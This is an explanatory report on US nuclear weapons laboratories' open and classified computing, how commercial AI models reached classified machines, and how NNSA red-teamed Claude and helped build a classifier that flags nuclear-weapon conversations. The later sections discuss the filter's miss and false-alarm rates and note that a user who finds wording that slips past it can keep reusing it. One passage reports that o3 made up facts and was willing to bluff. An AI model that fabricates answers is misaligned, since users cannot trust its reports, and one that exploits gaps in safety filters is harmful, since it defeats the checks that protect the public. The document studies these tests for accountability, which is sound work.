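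The dates for the Los Alamos machines are planned dates. Earlier announcements said both would be operational in 2027, but in July 2026 NNSA (2026) said the pair would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028.

NVIDIA, its supplier, promotes Vision as a place where scientists can test methods and train models before moving to "higher-consequence work". Livermore has worked this way for years. Before El Capitan, it used Sierra for classified work and Lassen, a smaller counterpart, for open work. It has also used a single machine for both in turn. Its Sequoia supercomputer first ran open science, which helped prepare it for weapons simulations, and finished moving to classified work in 2013, according to a Livermore announcement (Johnston 2013).

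The open side gains a good deal of computing power from these purchases. Tuolumne is more than twice as fast as Sierra, Livermore's leading classified machine a few years ago. Classified work also gains software from the Exascale Computing Project, a largely open Department of Energy program. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says its close work with the project prepared the way for national security programs on El Capitan.

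The advantage of a hybrid laboratory over two separate organizations with matching computers is that the same staff look after both machines, so someone who solves a problem on Tuolumne can apply the solution to El Capitan the next day. But some faults appear only when a program runs on tens of thousands of chips at once, and El Capitan has about 44,000 chips to Tuolumne's 4,600. Cleared staff have to find those faults on the classified machine.

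### Test problems that outsiders may see

A matching computer doesn't help outside programmers who can't see the classified program, so the laboratories write surrogate problems for them. These are unclassified tasks that strain a computer in the same way as the classified ones, and they often come with a small stand-in program called a proxy application.

LULESH, a well-known proxy application from Livermore, calculates how a blast wave spreads through a gas from a single point. Physicists worked out the exact answer in the 1940s, so anyone can check whether a new version gets it right. The physics is too simple to help a bomb designer, but the program divides space into cells and moves data among them much as a full-sized simulation of colliding or exploding materials does. Researchers have rewritten LULESH in several programming languages to see which made it faster or easier to maintain,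 and chip companies can run it on designs they haven't built.

At Los Alamos, a program called SNAP stands in for PARTISN, which calculates how neutrons travel through matter. SNAP does about the same amount of arithmetic and uses memory in a similar pattern, but its nuclear data is made up, so its answers have no physical meaning. A computer company can still use SNAP to learn whether PARTISN would run well on a new machine, and no one there needs a clearance to do so.

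Livermore has published a dataset of simulated laser fusion experiments, produced with a simplified program called JAG, for testing machine learning on this kind of physics. Each example pairs an experiment's settings with the images and measurements they would produce. A university group can use the dataset to build a better model, and Livermore can then try the same approach on data it can't share.

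Surrogate problems get the laboratories outside help with speed, memory use and learning methods, but little criticism of the secret physics, which the surrogates leave out. A surrogate may also differ from the original in some way that matters, or the original may change without anyone updating the surrogate. Outsiders can't detect either problem. Using surrogates well requires someone who knows both the secret program and what outside researchers need, and a hybrid laboratory is much more likely to employ such a person than a purely open or purely closed one. This seems one of the better arguments for hybrids, although nobody has measured how much time the practice saves.

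### Who decides what comes out

Even after a file has moved to an unclassified computer, its author must get a separate release review before sending it outside the laboratory.

According to *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018), derivative classifiers check documents for use inside the laboratory. They are nearly always senior scientists or engineers with Q clearances, and they must pass a test every two years. A specialist in the laboratory's Classification Office must check any document on a classified subject that is meant for the public, including testimony to Congress. Software must meet further requirements.

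Authors can skip review by the Classification Office if their work falls within a "designated unclassified subject area", a topic that the laboratory has already judged safe. They still submit the paper to the laboratory's approval system. This exemption probably speeds up open research considerably, because astronomy papers, for example, don't have to wait behind weapons papers for classification review.

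The reviewers work from official guides. The Department of Energy had 128 of them when it checked its collection for a report on classification guidance (Department of Energy, 2022). Reviewers at Livermore received 4,708 submissions from more than 1,300 authors in the first year of an online system, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. That is roughly 19 each working day. The laboratory built the system in three weeks when the pandemic stopped authors from carrying papers to classifiers by hand.

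There are few public figures on how long an ordinary review takes, but the department's classification regulation sets deadlines for difficult cases. If no guide covers information that may be Restricted Data, the laboratory must send it to the department's director of classification, who has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance already makes it classified. If the question is completely new, the director has 90 days from receiving it. The laboratory must treat the material as Secret until the director decides.

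Cleared staff who think a classification decision is wrong can challenge it, and the agency must give a first answer within 60 days. They can appeal if they disagree with the answer or have heard nothing after 180 days. New kinds of AI work are more likely than familiar physics to go through these slow procedures, because fewer classification guides will mention them.

Reviewers also have reason to be careful, because a leaked secret can cause a scandal, while needlessly holding back a paper usually annoys only its author. Most people in their position would lean toward caution, even though Sinkula notes that overclassifying also counts as a mistake and that honest mistakes rarely lead to a security infraction.

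### One method, from open paper to classified result

Suppose a team at Livermore finds a better way to train a neural network to imitate a physics simulation, so that the network can estimate in seconds what the simulation takes hours to compute. One member of the team is a graduate student without a security clearance.

The team publishes the method first, which should be fairly easy because the regulation presumes that mathematics and basic physics are unclassified. Other researchers download the program, find two mistakes and suggest an improvement. The team then tests the new version on Tuolumne, using the open laser fusion data, and the student helps from a university office.

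Next, a cleared member sends the program over the one-way link. It arrives within 15 minutes, but it relies on dozens of other pieces of software, and a computer with no internet connection can't download the missing ones. Someone must find each of them on the open side and send it across too, which could easily take several days.

The student has to stop here. The others retrain the network on classified simulations using El Capitan, and it makes large errors that never appeared in the open tests. They can't show the student the examples that went wrong. They can try to invent an unclassified problem that causes the same errors, but this might take longer than fixing the fault, and it might be impossible if the errors come from the classified physics. Probably the biggest loss in the process is that the person who knows the method best may never find out how it failed.

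Eventually the cleared members fix the fault and want to publish a change to the training method, a graph of the network's errors and the trained network itself.

The change to the method has the best chance of release, particularly if the researchers can demonstrate it on open data. The graph is riskier because it might show how a material behaves at the pressures inside a nuclear explosion. The regulation presumes that such information is Restricted Data if it is useful mainly for weapons.

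The trained network will almost certainly stay in the classified facility. It consists of millions or billions of numbers, and no reviewer could tell from reading them what they reveal. Researchers have shown that neural networks can memorize parts of their training data and that outsiders can sometimes recover those parts. The ordinary route out of the facility also wouldn't accept the file unless somebody converted the numbers to text, which wouldn't make them easier to review.

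The regulation suggests putting classified material in a separate addendum so that the rest can be released to the public. Here, cleared readers would get the full study, and everyone else would get a paper showing that the improved method works on laser fusion data. The paper might not explain why the team needed the improvement, so an outside group with the same problem could spend months rediscovering it.

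The laboratory still does better than a secret project with no open side. It got two free corrections and a student's help before the work became classified, and it may publish the improved method afterward. Two separate organizations, one open and one classified, could have handled the early steps nearly as well, since the classified one can also read open papers. The later steps would have been harder, because nobody on the open team would have known what went wrong on the classified side, or that there was anything worth trying to release.

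### When harmless facts add up to a secret

A reviewer can't always judge a document one fact at a time. Even if the names of a material and a weapon part are both public, the fact that the part contains that material could be classified. The department calls this classification by association.

Under classification by compilation, a large collection of similar pieces of unclassified information can become classified if their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. A reviewer may classify a compilation of possible Restricted Data only if a guide covers it; otherwise the department's director of classification decides. Nobody may mark individual paragraphs of such a document as secret or unclassified, because the classification applies to the compilation as a whole.

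Specialists have long disagreed about whether to classify collections of unclassified facts. Supporters say a good compilation saves an adversary a lot of work, while opponents reply that an adversary can assemble the same facts without help. AI strengthens the opponents' argument when the sources are already public, since a model can now do much of that work easily. But it makes the supporters' argument more urgent for unclassified files that the laboratories have never released, because an intruder could use AI to search thousands of them at once.

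Both rules could apply to an AI model. Training a model on a laboratory's unclassified reports gathers them into one file, and the handbook's definition of a document is broad enough to include any digital record. A model that searches the reports without being trained on them could combine two facts from different places in one answer. Sinkula warned of the same problem with email, where someone can create a classified association by adding a comment to an earlier message.

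The Department of Energy's general AI policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), offers only partial help. It tells staff to follow the restrictions on any data they use to train or query a model. They must consider their queries both individually and together, and consult a classification expert if they are unsure. If a model unexpectedly produces controlled information, they must follow the usual procedure for data that has ended up in the wrong place.

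But the policy doesn't mention classification by compilation. Combining documents can produce classified information even when every label is correct and staff follow it. The policy also exempts AI in basic and applied research and in national security systems, and leaves the laboratories' contractor staff under existing rules, so it doesn't cover much of the work most likely to raise this problem.

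Government-wide guidance doesn't settle the matter either. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) forbids agency staff to put classified or controlled information into AI systems connected to the internet or other unapproved networks. It gives no rule for a model that assembles a secret from unclassified material. The older regulation still applies, so a laboratory could ask the director of classification about a particular model. One of the department's non-public guides may already cover such a model.

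The Department of Energy is making its public research easier for machines to read. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes how the department's scientific information office publishes unclassified results and provides connections for AI and large-scale analysis. Classifying a model that a laboratory built from this collection would do little good if anyone else could build the same one. The case for caution is stronger when a collection includes unreleased reports.

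### A break-in and a mistake

In July 2025 hackers broke into NNSA through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. A flaw in the version that organizations host on their own servers let intruders run programs on those servers remotely. ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication on the nuclear weapons complex, reported Microsoft's finding that three Chinese groups had been using the flaw since as early as July 7.

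The attack began to affect the Department of Energy on July 18, its press secretary, Ben Dietderich, said in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily. He said it had reached only a small number of systems, which the department was restoring. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cited an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, who said no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised. Other parts of the department were also hit, though ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap Up* (2025) reported that its environmental cleanup office was not.

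These reports are consistent with a working air gap, but the attack was a weak test of it because there is no public evidence that the hackers tried to cross it. The department instead said the damage was limited because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud service, which did not have the flaw. The department and an anonymous source also gave their reassurances about the data within days of the attack, before a full investigation could have finished.

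A hacker could try to reach a classified network by hiding malware in a file transferred to it. Livermore makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses in transferred files. Malware that got through might damage data or disrupt work, but it could not send secrets back over the one-way link.

Employees can defeat the separation more easily. In September 2025 the Department of Energy announced an investigation into classified work on unapproved computers at the Special Technologies Laboratory in Santa Barbara, California, which belongs to NNSA's Nevada sites. Its *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) named the contractor responsible for the work but did not establish that the contractor had broken any rule. An air gap does not protect against this kind of mistake, because the classified information is already on the wrong computer.

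## How do commercial AI models reach classified computers?

Commercial AI models have reached classified American computers by two routes. Los Alamos put a copy of OpenAI's o3 on a supercomputer that the laboratory runs. NNSA tested Anthropic's Claude in a top secret environment on Amazon's cloud. Each arrangement became known within about five months of the model's public release, but there is no public sign that Los Alamos has since replaced o3.

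### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The supercomputer, Venado, opened in April 2024 and spent its first year on open science, including work on new materials and energy grids. On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on it. (A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.) The laboratory would move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it.

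The agreement left the choice of model open. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model" and said it would work with Microsoft to install it. The laboratories benefited from this flexibility because they got o3, which OpenAI released to the public on April 16, 2025, instead of o1, which had been out since December.

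In May an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The briefcases held the weights of an OpenAI model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Accounts differ on when Venado changed networks. Vox puts the move in August and reports that scientists used the model for a wide range of research before then. But Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described the machine as already moving in mid-May. The move may have lasted from May to August. On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on the classified network. NNSA's version of the announcement (2025) mentions only "o-series"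 models, but OpenAI has since confirmed that the model was o3.

The planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, told Vox that AI might also help find explosives that are less likely to go off if dropped, or weapon parts that are cheaper to make.

### The steps in between

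Copying the weights is the easy part. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or in the memory of about a dozen of Venado's 2,560 main chips. The guards were presumably there mostly to protect OpenAI, since a rival company or foreign government that stole the weights could run o3 without paying to develop it.

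On federal networks, a senior official must then review how the new system might leak or fail, and sign an authorization that accepts the remaining risk. Reviewers can inspect at least some of the code in ordinary software, but inspecting a model's weights tells them very little about what the model will do, so they have to rely on testing it and limiting what it can reach. Venado's air gap keeps the model off the internet, but it doesn't protect the other files on the same network.

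The laboratory must also run the model without the company's usual support. Engineers can fix faults and change settings at any hour in the data centers that run the public version of ChatGPT, but OpenAI's engineers can't log in to Venado from their office. Laboratory staff have to keep the model running, using software that works without an outside connection. Features such as web search need a local substitute or must be removed.

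OpenAI also can't watch for misuse on classified computers as it does on its own service. For the laboratories' nuclear security work, it said the partnership would include "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on safety from OpenAI researchers with clearances. If o3 fails on a classified problem, those researchers may be the only people at the company allowed to see the failure.

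Users type questions at their desktop computers, as they would with any chatbot. Enforcing need-to-know is harder. Staff at three laboratories share Venado, and a Sandia engineer isn't necessarily allowed to see everything that a Los Alamos designer types. A model does not learn from a conversation unless somebody trains it on the text, so secrets don't spread between users through its weights. They can spread through saved conversations and any documents the model searches, so both need the same access rules as the original files.

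Training a model on classified data would be more awkward, because everyone who used the model could then draw on that data. It seems unlikely that anyone has yet trained a model as capable as o3 on the records of more than 1,000 American nuclear tests, although Vox describes those records as training data for AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, a fact sheet from August 2026, lists building "frontier-class" models from weapons test data among the things that sustained investment would make possible.

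A laboratory has to repeat much of this work for each new version of a model. OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT overnight, but Los Alamos has to bring in the new weights, test them, get whatever approval the change requires, and check that programs written for the old model still work.

The dates suggest that most of the delay in 2025 came after OpenAI delivered the weights, which it did between 15 and 45 days after releasing o3 to the public. Another three to four months passed before the announcement, and moving Venado probably took much of that time. Venado won't have to move again, so a replacement for o3 should arrive faster than o3 did.

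Open research suffered from the move. Venado had no open twin, as El Capitan has in Tuolumne, and Vox reports that a number of scientific projects lost their machine. This was a big reason for ordering Mission and Vision. In August 2025 the laboratory still planned to install another AI machine for basic science in 2026. If it meant Vision, the scientists will have to wait longer, because NNSA no longer expects that machine before 2027. They could still use OpenAI's models over the internet, but they lost time on one of the world's 20 fastest computers. A hybrid institution can speed up its classified work by taking equipment from its open work, and a study of only the classified side would miss the loss to open research.

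### How far behind was o3?

OpenAI's o3 reached the classified network at most 134 days (4.4 months) after its public release, counting to the August 28 announcement. The lag was shorter if the model was already running there before the announcement, but it was at least three and a half months if Vox is right that the move happened in August. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on August 7, so o3 was no longer the company's best model by the time of the announcement.

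The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 4.4 months of progress is about 5 points, a quarter of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

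This figure is rough because it depends on o3 having been about the best model available when it came out, and on the two-year average holding for those particular months. But progress comes in jumps. OpenAI's lead model changed on a single day in August, three weeks before the announcement, so a slightly quicker installation would have looked much better. The figure also depends on the index measuring something that matters to a weapons laboratory. No public benchmark tests whether a model can help explain how a 40-year-old piece of plutonium behaves, and for that task a slightly older model that can read the secret data may be far more useful than the newest model that can't.

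The lag on the first day is only part of the delay, because the model keeps aging until it is replaced. If each new model arrives L months after its public release and is replaced T months later, its age rises from L to L + T and averages L + T/2 months. With a lag of 4.4 months and a replacement once a year, the average age is 10.4 months, which is about 12 points of progress. Halving the lag would reduce the average age to 8.2 months. Keeping the same lag but replacing the model every six months would reduce it to 7.4. A laboratory that wants current tools should therefore care at least as much about regular updates as about a quick first installation.

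It is unclear whether the OpenAI models on Venado have been updated. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025) refers to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado without naming a version, and its *Advancing the next era of national science* (July 2026) uses the same words. A 2026 OpenAI letter recommending more computing power for the government calls o3 the "then-frontier" model on Venado and presents the installation as a past success. The August 2026 fact sheet from Los Alamos promotes the machine but doesn't say which models it runs.

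If o3 is still the newest model there in December 2026, it is nearly 20 months old. At Epoch's rate, it is about 23 points behind, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The laboratories may well have installed something newer without announcing it, since they have little reason to publish details of a classified system. But both the laboratory and OpenAI publicized o3, so they would probably publicize a successor too. The current lag could be anywhere from a few weeks to 20 months.

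OpenAI gave a limited group of customers access to GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to release it generally within weeks. By August 4, 39 days after the limited release and fewer after the general one, the new models were available in the version of ChatGPT that federal agencies may use for unclassified work, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). The service already had approval under FedRAMP, the government's security program for unclassified cloud services, so OpenAI was adding a model to a system that officials had accepted. The Venado deployment, by contrast, required changing networks and getting a large language model running there for the first time.

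| Model | Government system | First public release | In use by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Top secret environment, Amazon cloud | June 2024 | November 2024 | At most 5 months |
| o3 | Venado, classified | April 16, 2025 | August 28, 2025 | At most 4.4 months |
| GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT for agencies, unclassified | June 26, 2026 (limited) | August 4, 2026 | 39 days |
| Any successor to o3 | Venado, classified | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

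A lab can run its own copy of a commercial model as a middle step between the open internet and the classified network. Sandia Lab News reported that in May 2024 Sandia set up a copy of ChatGPT in a separate part of Microsoft's cloud so that employees could ask sensitive but unclassified questions. This lets staff learn what a chatbot is good for, and find some of its faults, before they have one on a classified machine.

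### Renting a model in a classified cloud

A classified cloud is a group of data centers that a company such as Amazon runs for the government, with cleared staff and no link to the public internet. An agency that uses one doesn't need its own supercomputer. The cloud company maintains the machines, and an AI company supplies the models.

In November 2024 Anthropic disclosed that NNSA had been testing whether Claude would help someone make a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the company believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The tests began in April with Claude 3 Sonnet, released in March. Axios doesn't say whether the top secret environment was ready that early, but if it was, the model reached it less than two months after release. By November NNSA was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet,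 released in June, so that model took at most five months.

NNSA's testers therefore got a newer model within the first seven months of the project, whereas Venado has had no publicly known update in 15 months. This is some evidence that clouds make updating easier, plausibly because the cloud company can prepare one new version for many customers. But the two projects were very different. The small group of testers needed the latest Claude because an assessment of an old model would soon be useless, while Venado serves researchers at three laboratories, who may care more about a stable tool.

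Cloud computing came later for nuclear weapons data. Approval to hold top secret information doesn't automatically cover Restricted Data. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud, set up with Amazon, for information up to Secret Restricted Data. The agency says it is the first cloud with "enterprise authorization" for such data. The term suggests that one approval covers all NNSA sites. The cloud will connect the weapons laboratories with the plants that make weapon parts, and will run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, the government's program to speed up science with AI.

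The announcement doesn't name an AI model, so there is no lag to compare with Venado's. But it does show how much time the legal category can add. The cloud for Restricted Data opened about 19 months after the news of Claude in a top secret environment. Venado ran o3 for ten of those months, since a laboratory with its own classified supercomputer didn't have to wait for the cloud.

Los Alamos also has more control over a model on its own machine. It can decide which projects get computing time, keep the records of what users ask, and keep an old version for as long as it likes. Keeping old versions is useful in weapons work, where a later team may need to repeat a calculation exactly. But the laboratory has to do the maintenance, and it can't easily add capacity. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Vox that demand for the new tool was overwhelming from the start.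 A classified cloud can't use spare machines from Amazon's public cloud when demand is high, so it can grow only by adding machines to the special data centers.

OpenAI says in its letter that Venado shows why the government should buy computing power before it knows exactly what it will need. OpenAI could sell more models to run on the machines if the government took this advice, but its point about Venado is fair. The laboratory had the computer in place a year before o3's public release, and ordering one afterward would have taken far longer than 134 days.

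Both routes make the government dependent on a few companies, though in different ways. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers to comply with a government directive (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). That month parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to one of the two, Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026). OpenAI couldn't switch off o3 on Venado from outside, because the weights are inside the air gap, so the laboratory is protected from a sudden loss. But OpenAI could still refuse to send the next model, and its contract might oblige the laboratory to stop using this one.

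Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that on a large scale "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". For most of the laboratory's history, the government paid for the most advanced computing, and companies found uses for it later. NNSA now has to ask companies what they can offer. In December 2025 it sent them a request for information about AI it could build into its critical operations, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Requests Information On AI capabilities In National Security*.

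The Los Alamos fact sheet proposes that the laboratory build its own model, which no company could withdraw and which would be trained on the weapons data from the start. But the frontier developers have much larger computers and many more AI researchers, so a laboratory model that took two years to build might be worse than the commercial one it replaced, even on weapons problems. Training a commercial model further on secret data would be cheaper, if the company allowed it.

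### No public measure of the benefit

Nobody has published measurements of how o3 has affected research at the weapons laboratories, or figures for how many people use it, how much time it saves them or how often it is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from officials who chose to buy the system and the company that supplied it.

Grider said he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". This is decent evidence that staff find the tool useful, since cleared scientists are busy and don't have to use it. It doesn't show whether they get more done, because people can enjoy a tool and overestimate how much it helps them, and Grider was in charge of the computers that run it. Vox's reporter visited in January 2026 but was not allowed to ask the model anything.

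There is also little evidence from the open side. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts hundreds of applications of OpenAI's models across the national laboratories, but an application can be anything from a new material to a summary of a meeting. At an event that OpenAI helped to organize, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried models on problems from their own fields. Bent, a Los Alamos researcher at the event, asked a model to write code for simulating natural gas pipelines. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models*, Bent said the result was good enough to go directly into an existing program. This is the easiest case for a model, because Bent already knew the subject well and could compare the answer with earlier work.

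Errors may be harder to catch on classified problems because fewer people are allowed to look at them. In OpenAI's tests, o3 made up facts about people roughly twice as often as o1 did. When the AI safety researcher van der Weij posted about the Vox article on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that o3 was willing to bluff and hoped the laboratories had used it only where they could check the answers. They can check a lot of physics by running a simulation or doing an experiment, but a plausible, wrong summary of old test reports would be harder to notice. Classified users also keep o3's faults until their next update, while public users have moved to later models, which have faults of their own.

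The laboratories could probably release some numbers without revealing anything sensitive. A foreign government would learn almost nothing about warheads from a count of weekly users. A comparison of staff doing unclassified tasks with and without o3 would be even better, and Los Alamos has the scientists and the unclassified problems to run one.

### Does buying a model remove the delay?

Buying models has so far shortened the delay but not removed it. Four or five months is short for government technology, and the laboratories could hardly have built a model as good as o3 in that time. But AI advances so quickly that this delay still left them one model behind on the day of the announcement, and they fall further behind until someone installs an update.

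The delay could shrink further. In July 2026 OpenAI promised to give trusted laboratory leaders early access to selected models so they could prepare their tests and computers in advance. It had already planned to show officials some unreleased features on the day of the Los Alamos agreement, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. President Trump has also signed an order under which companies may let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. If the people who approve classified systems could start work during that month, a model might reach Venado only a few weeks after its public release. Neither arrangement guarantees this, since the order is voluntary and concerns security risks, and OpenAI's offer doesn't mention classified networks.

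It is less clear whether doing both open and classified work helped Los Alamos. The laboratory had already worked with OpenAI on open projects, including studies of how well o1 could reason and whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI therefore knew the laboratory before handing over the weights. According to Vox, staff could also use o3 on ordinary science before the machine was air-gapped, and fix problems while people without clearances could still help. Both advantages would be hard for a wholly secret organization to copy.

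But secret organizations have been getting models too. The week before NNSA's tests became public, Anthropic announced a deal with Amazon and the software company Palantir to supply Claude to American intelligence agencies, which publish very little research. The agencies needed a contract and a classified cloud, but not an open laboratory alongside. There is therefore little sign that laboratories doing both open and classified work get models sooner than closed organizations that buy from the same companies.

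A hybrid could do better at getting faults fixed. When o3 makes a mistake on a secret problem, someone who works on both sides might be able to reproduce it in a surrogate problem and send that to OpenAI's ordinary engineers. Otherwise the next model may have the same weakness. Neither the laboratory nor OpenAI has described doing this for o3.

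## How do the laboratories test AI models for nuclear and biological danger?

NNSA's weapons experts question AI models in a secure environment, then tell the developer which kinds of conversation to watch for. Anthropic used this advice to build a filter that it runs on some conversations with Claude. In a small test for biological danger, Los Alamos and OpenAI had ten people with no laboratory experience attempt a harmless experiment with a chatbot's help. A government task force also has experts from ten national laboratories help test new models, sometimes before the public can use them.

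### Why a company can't test for nuclear danger alone

Suppose a chatbot tells a user how thick a certain part of a nuclear weapon should be. A wrong figure may only waste the user's time, but a correct one is a serious problem for the company. Perhaps nobody there would know the figure was correct, because it is Restricted Data and no open book gives it. Hiring a retired weapons designer would not fully solve this, because the designer must still keep the figure secret and would reveal it by telling colleagues which answers were right. Even a good set of test questions could be sensitive, since it would show which details a bomb designer needs.

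Anthropic gave much the same reason for going to the government, saying that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company can't easily evaluate the risks alone. NNSA has the nuclear weapons knowledge but doesn't build frontier models, so it needs a company to supply one.

Chemistry and biology are easier for outsiders to test, because published papers contain much of the dangerous knowledge and a company can hire people to grade the answers. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released a chemistry test called DualChem, developed with a testing center in the Commerce Department. Experts chose its 600 questions, all about chemistry that could do good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the roughly 30 models Scale tested were generally right about half the time, and the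 best was right about 67% of the time. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use.

Scale keeps the DualChem data private because a model that has seen a test can do well on it without being more capable. However, this secrecy also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are good.

### From red teaming to a filter

NNSA began red teaming Claude in April 2024, in a pilot program due to run through February 2025. Axios reported that Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found but planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests.

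After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that someone is asking about developing a nuclear weapon and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team see it. The list may still be classified, and neither side has published it.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. (It is unrelated to the laboratories' derivative classifiers, who are people.) Testing the program was difficult because NNSA couldn't hand over classified material and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. Instead, NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 artificial ones, some harmful and some benign, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic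 ran these through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores agreed with the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the program, and they repeated the cycle.

An entire AI model went into the secure environment, and a list of indicators, some example prompts and a series of judgments on labels came out. As far as is publicly known, the testers' conversations with Claude stayed inside, as did the reasons a particular indicator matters. The list serves a similar purpose to the surrogate problems that the weapons laboratories write for chip companies.

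Anthropic said that bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company was harder than any of the technical work. Staff at hybrid institutions get practice at this through release review. Anthropic thanked people at both NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories but did not explain who had done what, so it is unclear how much the laboratories contributed.

Anthropic was already using the classifier when it announced it on August 21, 2025, about 16 months after the red teaming began. By then, Anthropic had replaced the versions of Claude that NNSA tested in 2024. That matters less for a filter than for a report on one model's abilities, because a filter screens conversations and can stay in place when the model changes. Anthropic also said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The partnership proved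 less durable. By March 2026, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026).

### What the test results mean

In the test on artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the classifier labeled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign.

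Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the three figures are enough to work it out. If h is the harmful share of the test set, the share of correct labels is

0.948 × h + 1 × (1 − h) = 0.962

which gives h ≈ 0.73. About 73% of the test set was harmful. If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 were benign.

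In real conversations, almost everyone who mentions uranium to a chatbot is a student, an engineer, a novelist or someone reading the news. The false alarm rate therefore matters a great deal for a filter that monitors real users, and a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that the rate is low. Even on a larger test with 300 benign prompts, a filter with a true false alarm rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of making no errors, so a perfect score would rule out only rates well above 1%. With 80 benign prompts, a filter with a rate of nearly 4% would have the same chance of a perfect score.

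Suppose, for illustration, that a million conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At a rate of 0.01%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of its flags would be correct. A small team could read every flagged conversation at the lower rate but would struggle at the higher one. The published test can't show which rate is closer to the real one.

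The missed 5.2% is also hard to interpret. Someone seriously working on a weapon would probably have many conversations, and a filter that catches 95% of them should soon flag one. But a person who finds wording that gets past the filter can keep using it, so after one miss, another is much more likely.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that only discussed current events. A second program, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly marked these as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier has performed well on real conversations, but it gave no false alarm rate for them.

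The filter also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending Claude deliberately alarming prompts and didn't know the filter was running. This was in one way a fairer test than the one with artificial prompts, because the testers couldn't adapt to the filter. But a careful weapons scientist would presumably write less alarming prompts than they did.

### Two objections to the filter

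Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the filter protects anyone. The institute summarizes Khlaaf's view of Anthropic's promise as "both a magic trick and security theater". A language model is limited by its training data, so a model that wasn't trained on nuclear secrets can't leak them, with or without a filter.

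A person can get quite far toward a bomb without reading any secrets. In the 1960s Livermore asked a few young physicists with no access to classified weapons information to design a nuclear explosive from public sources. It took them less than three years, and weapons experts judged the result credible. A model that has read the same public sources and reasons well might help someone do this faster, even if it contains no warhead designs. The filter could also be useful when Claude doesn't know the answer, because it can identify users who keep asking how to build a weapon.

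Khlaaf's point applies more strongly to the red teaming. If NNSA got nothing dangerous from Claude, the model might be safe, the testers might have asked the wrong questions, or the model might have lacked the knowledge. A later model with better reasoning could then fail the same test. The physicists at Livermore produced only a design on paper, and a bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely and a chatbot cannot supply. The filter guards against a real danger, but that danger is probably small from anyone except a government, which would have its own physicists.

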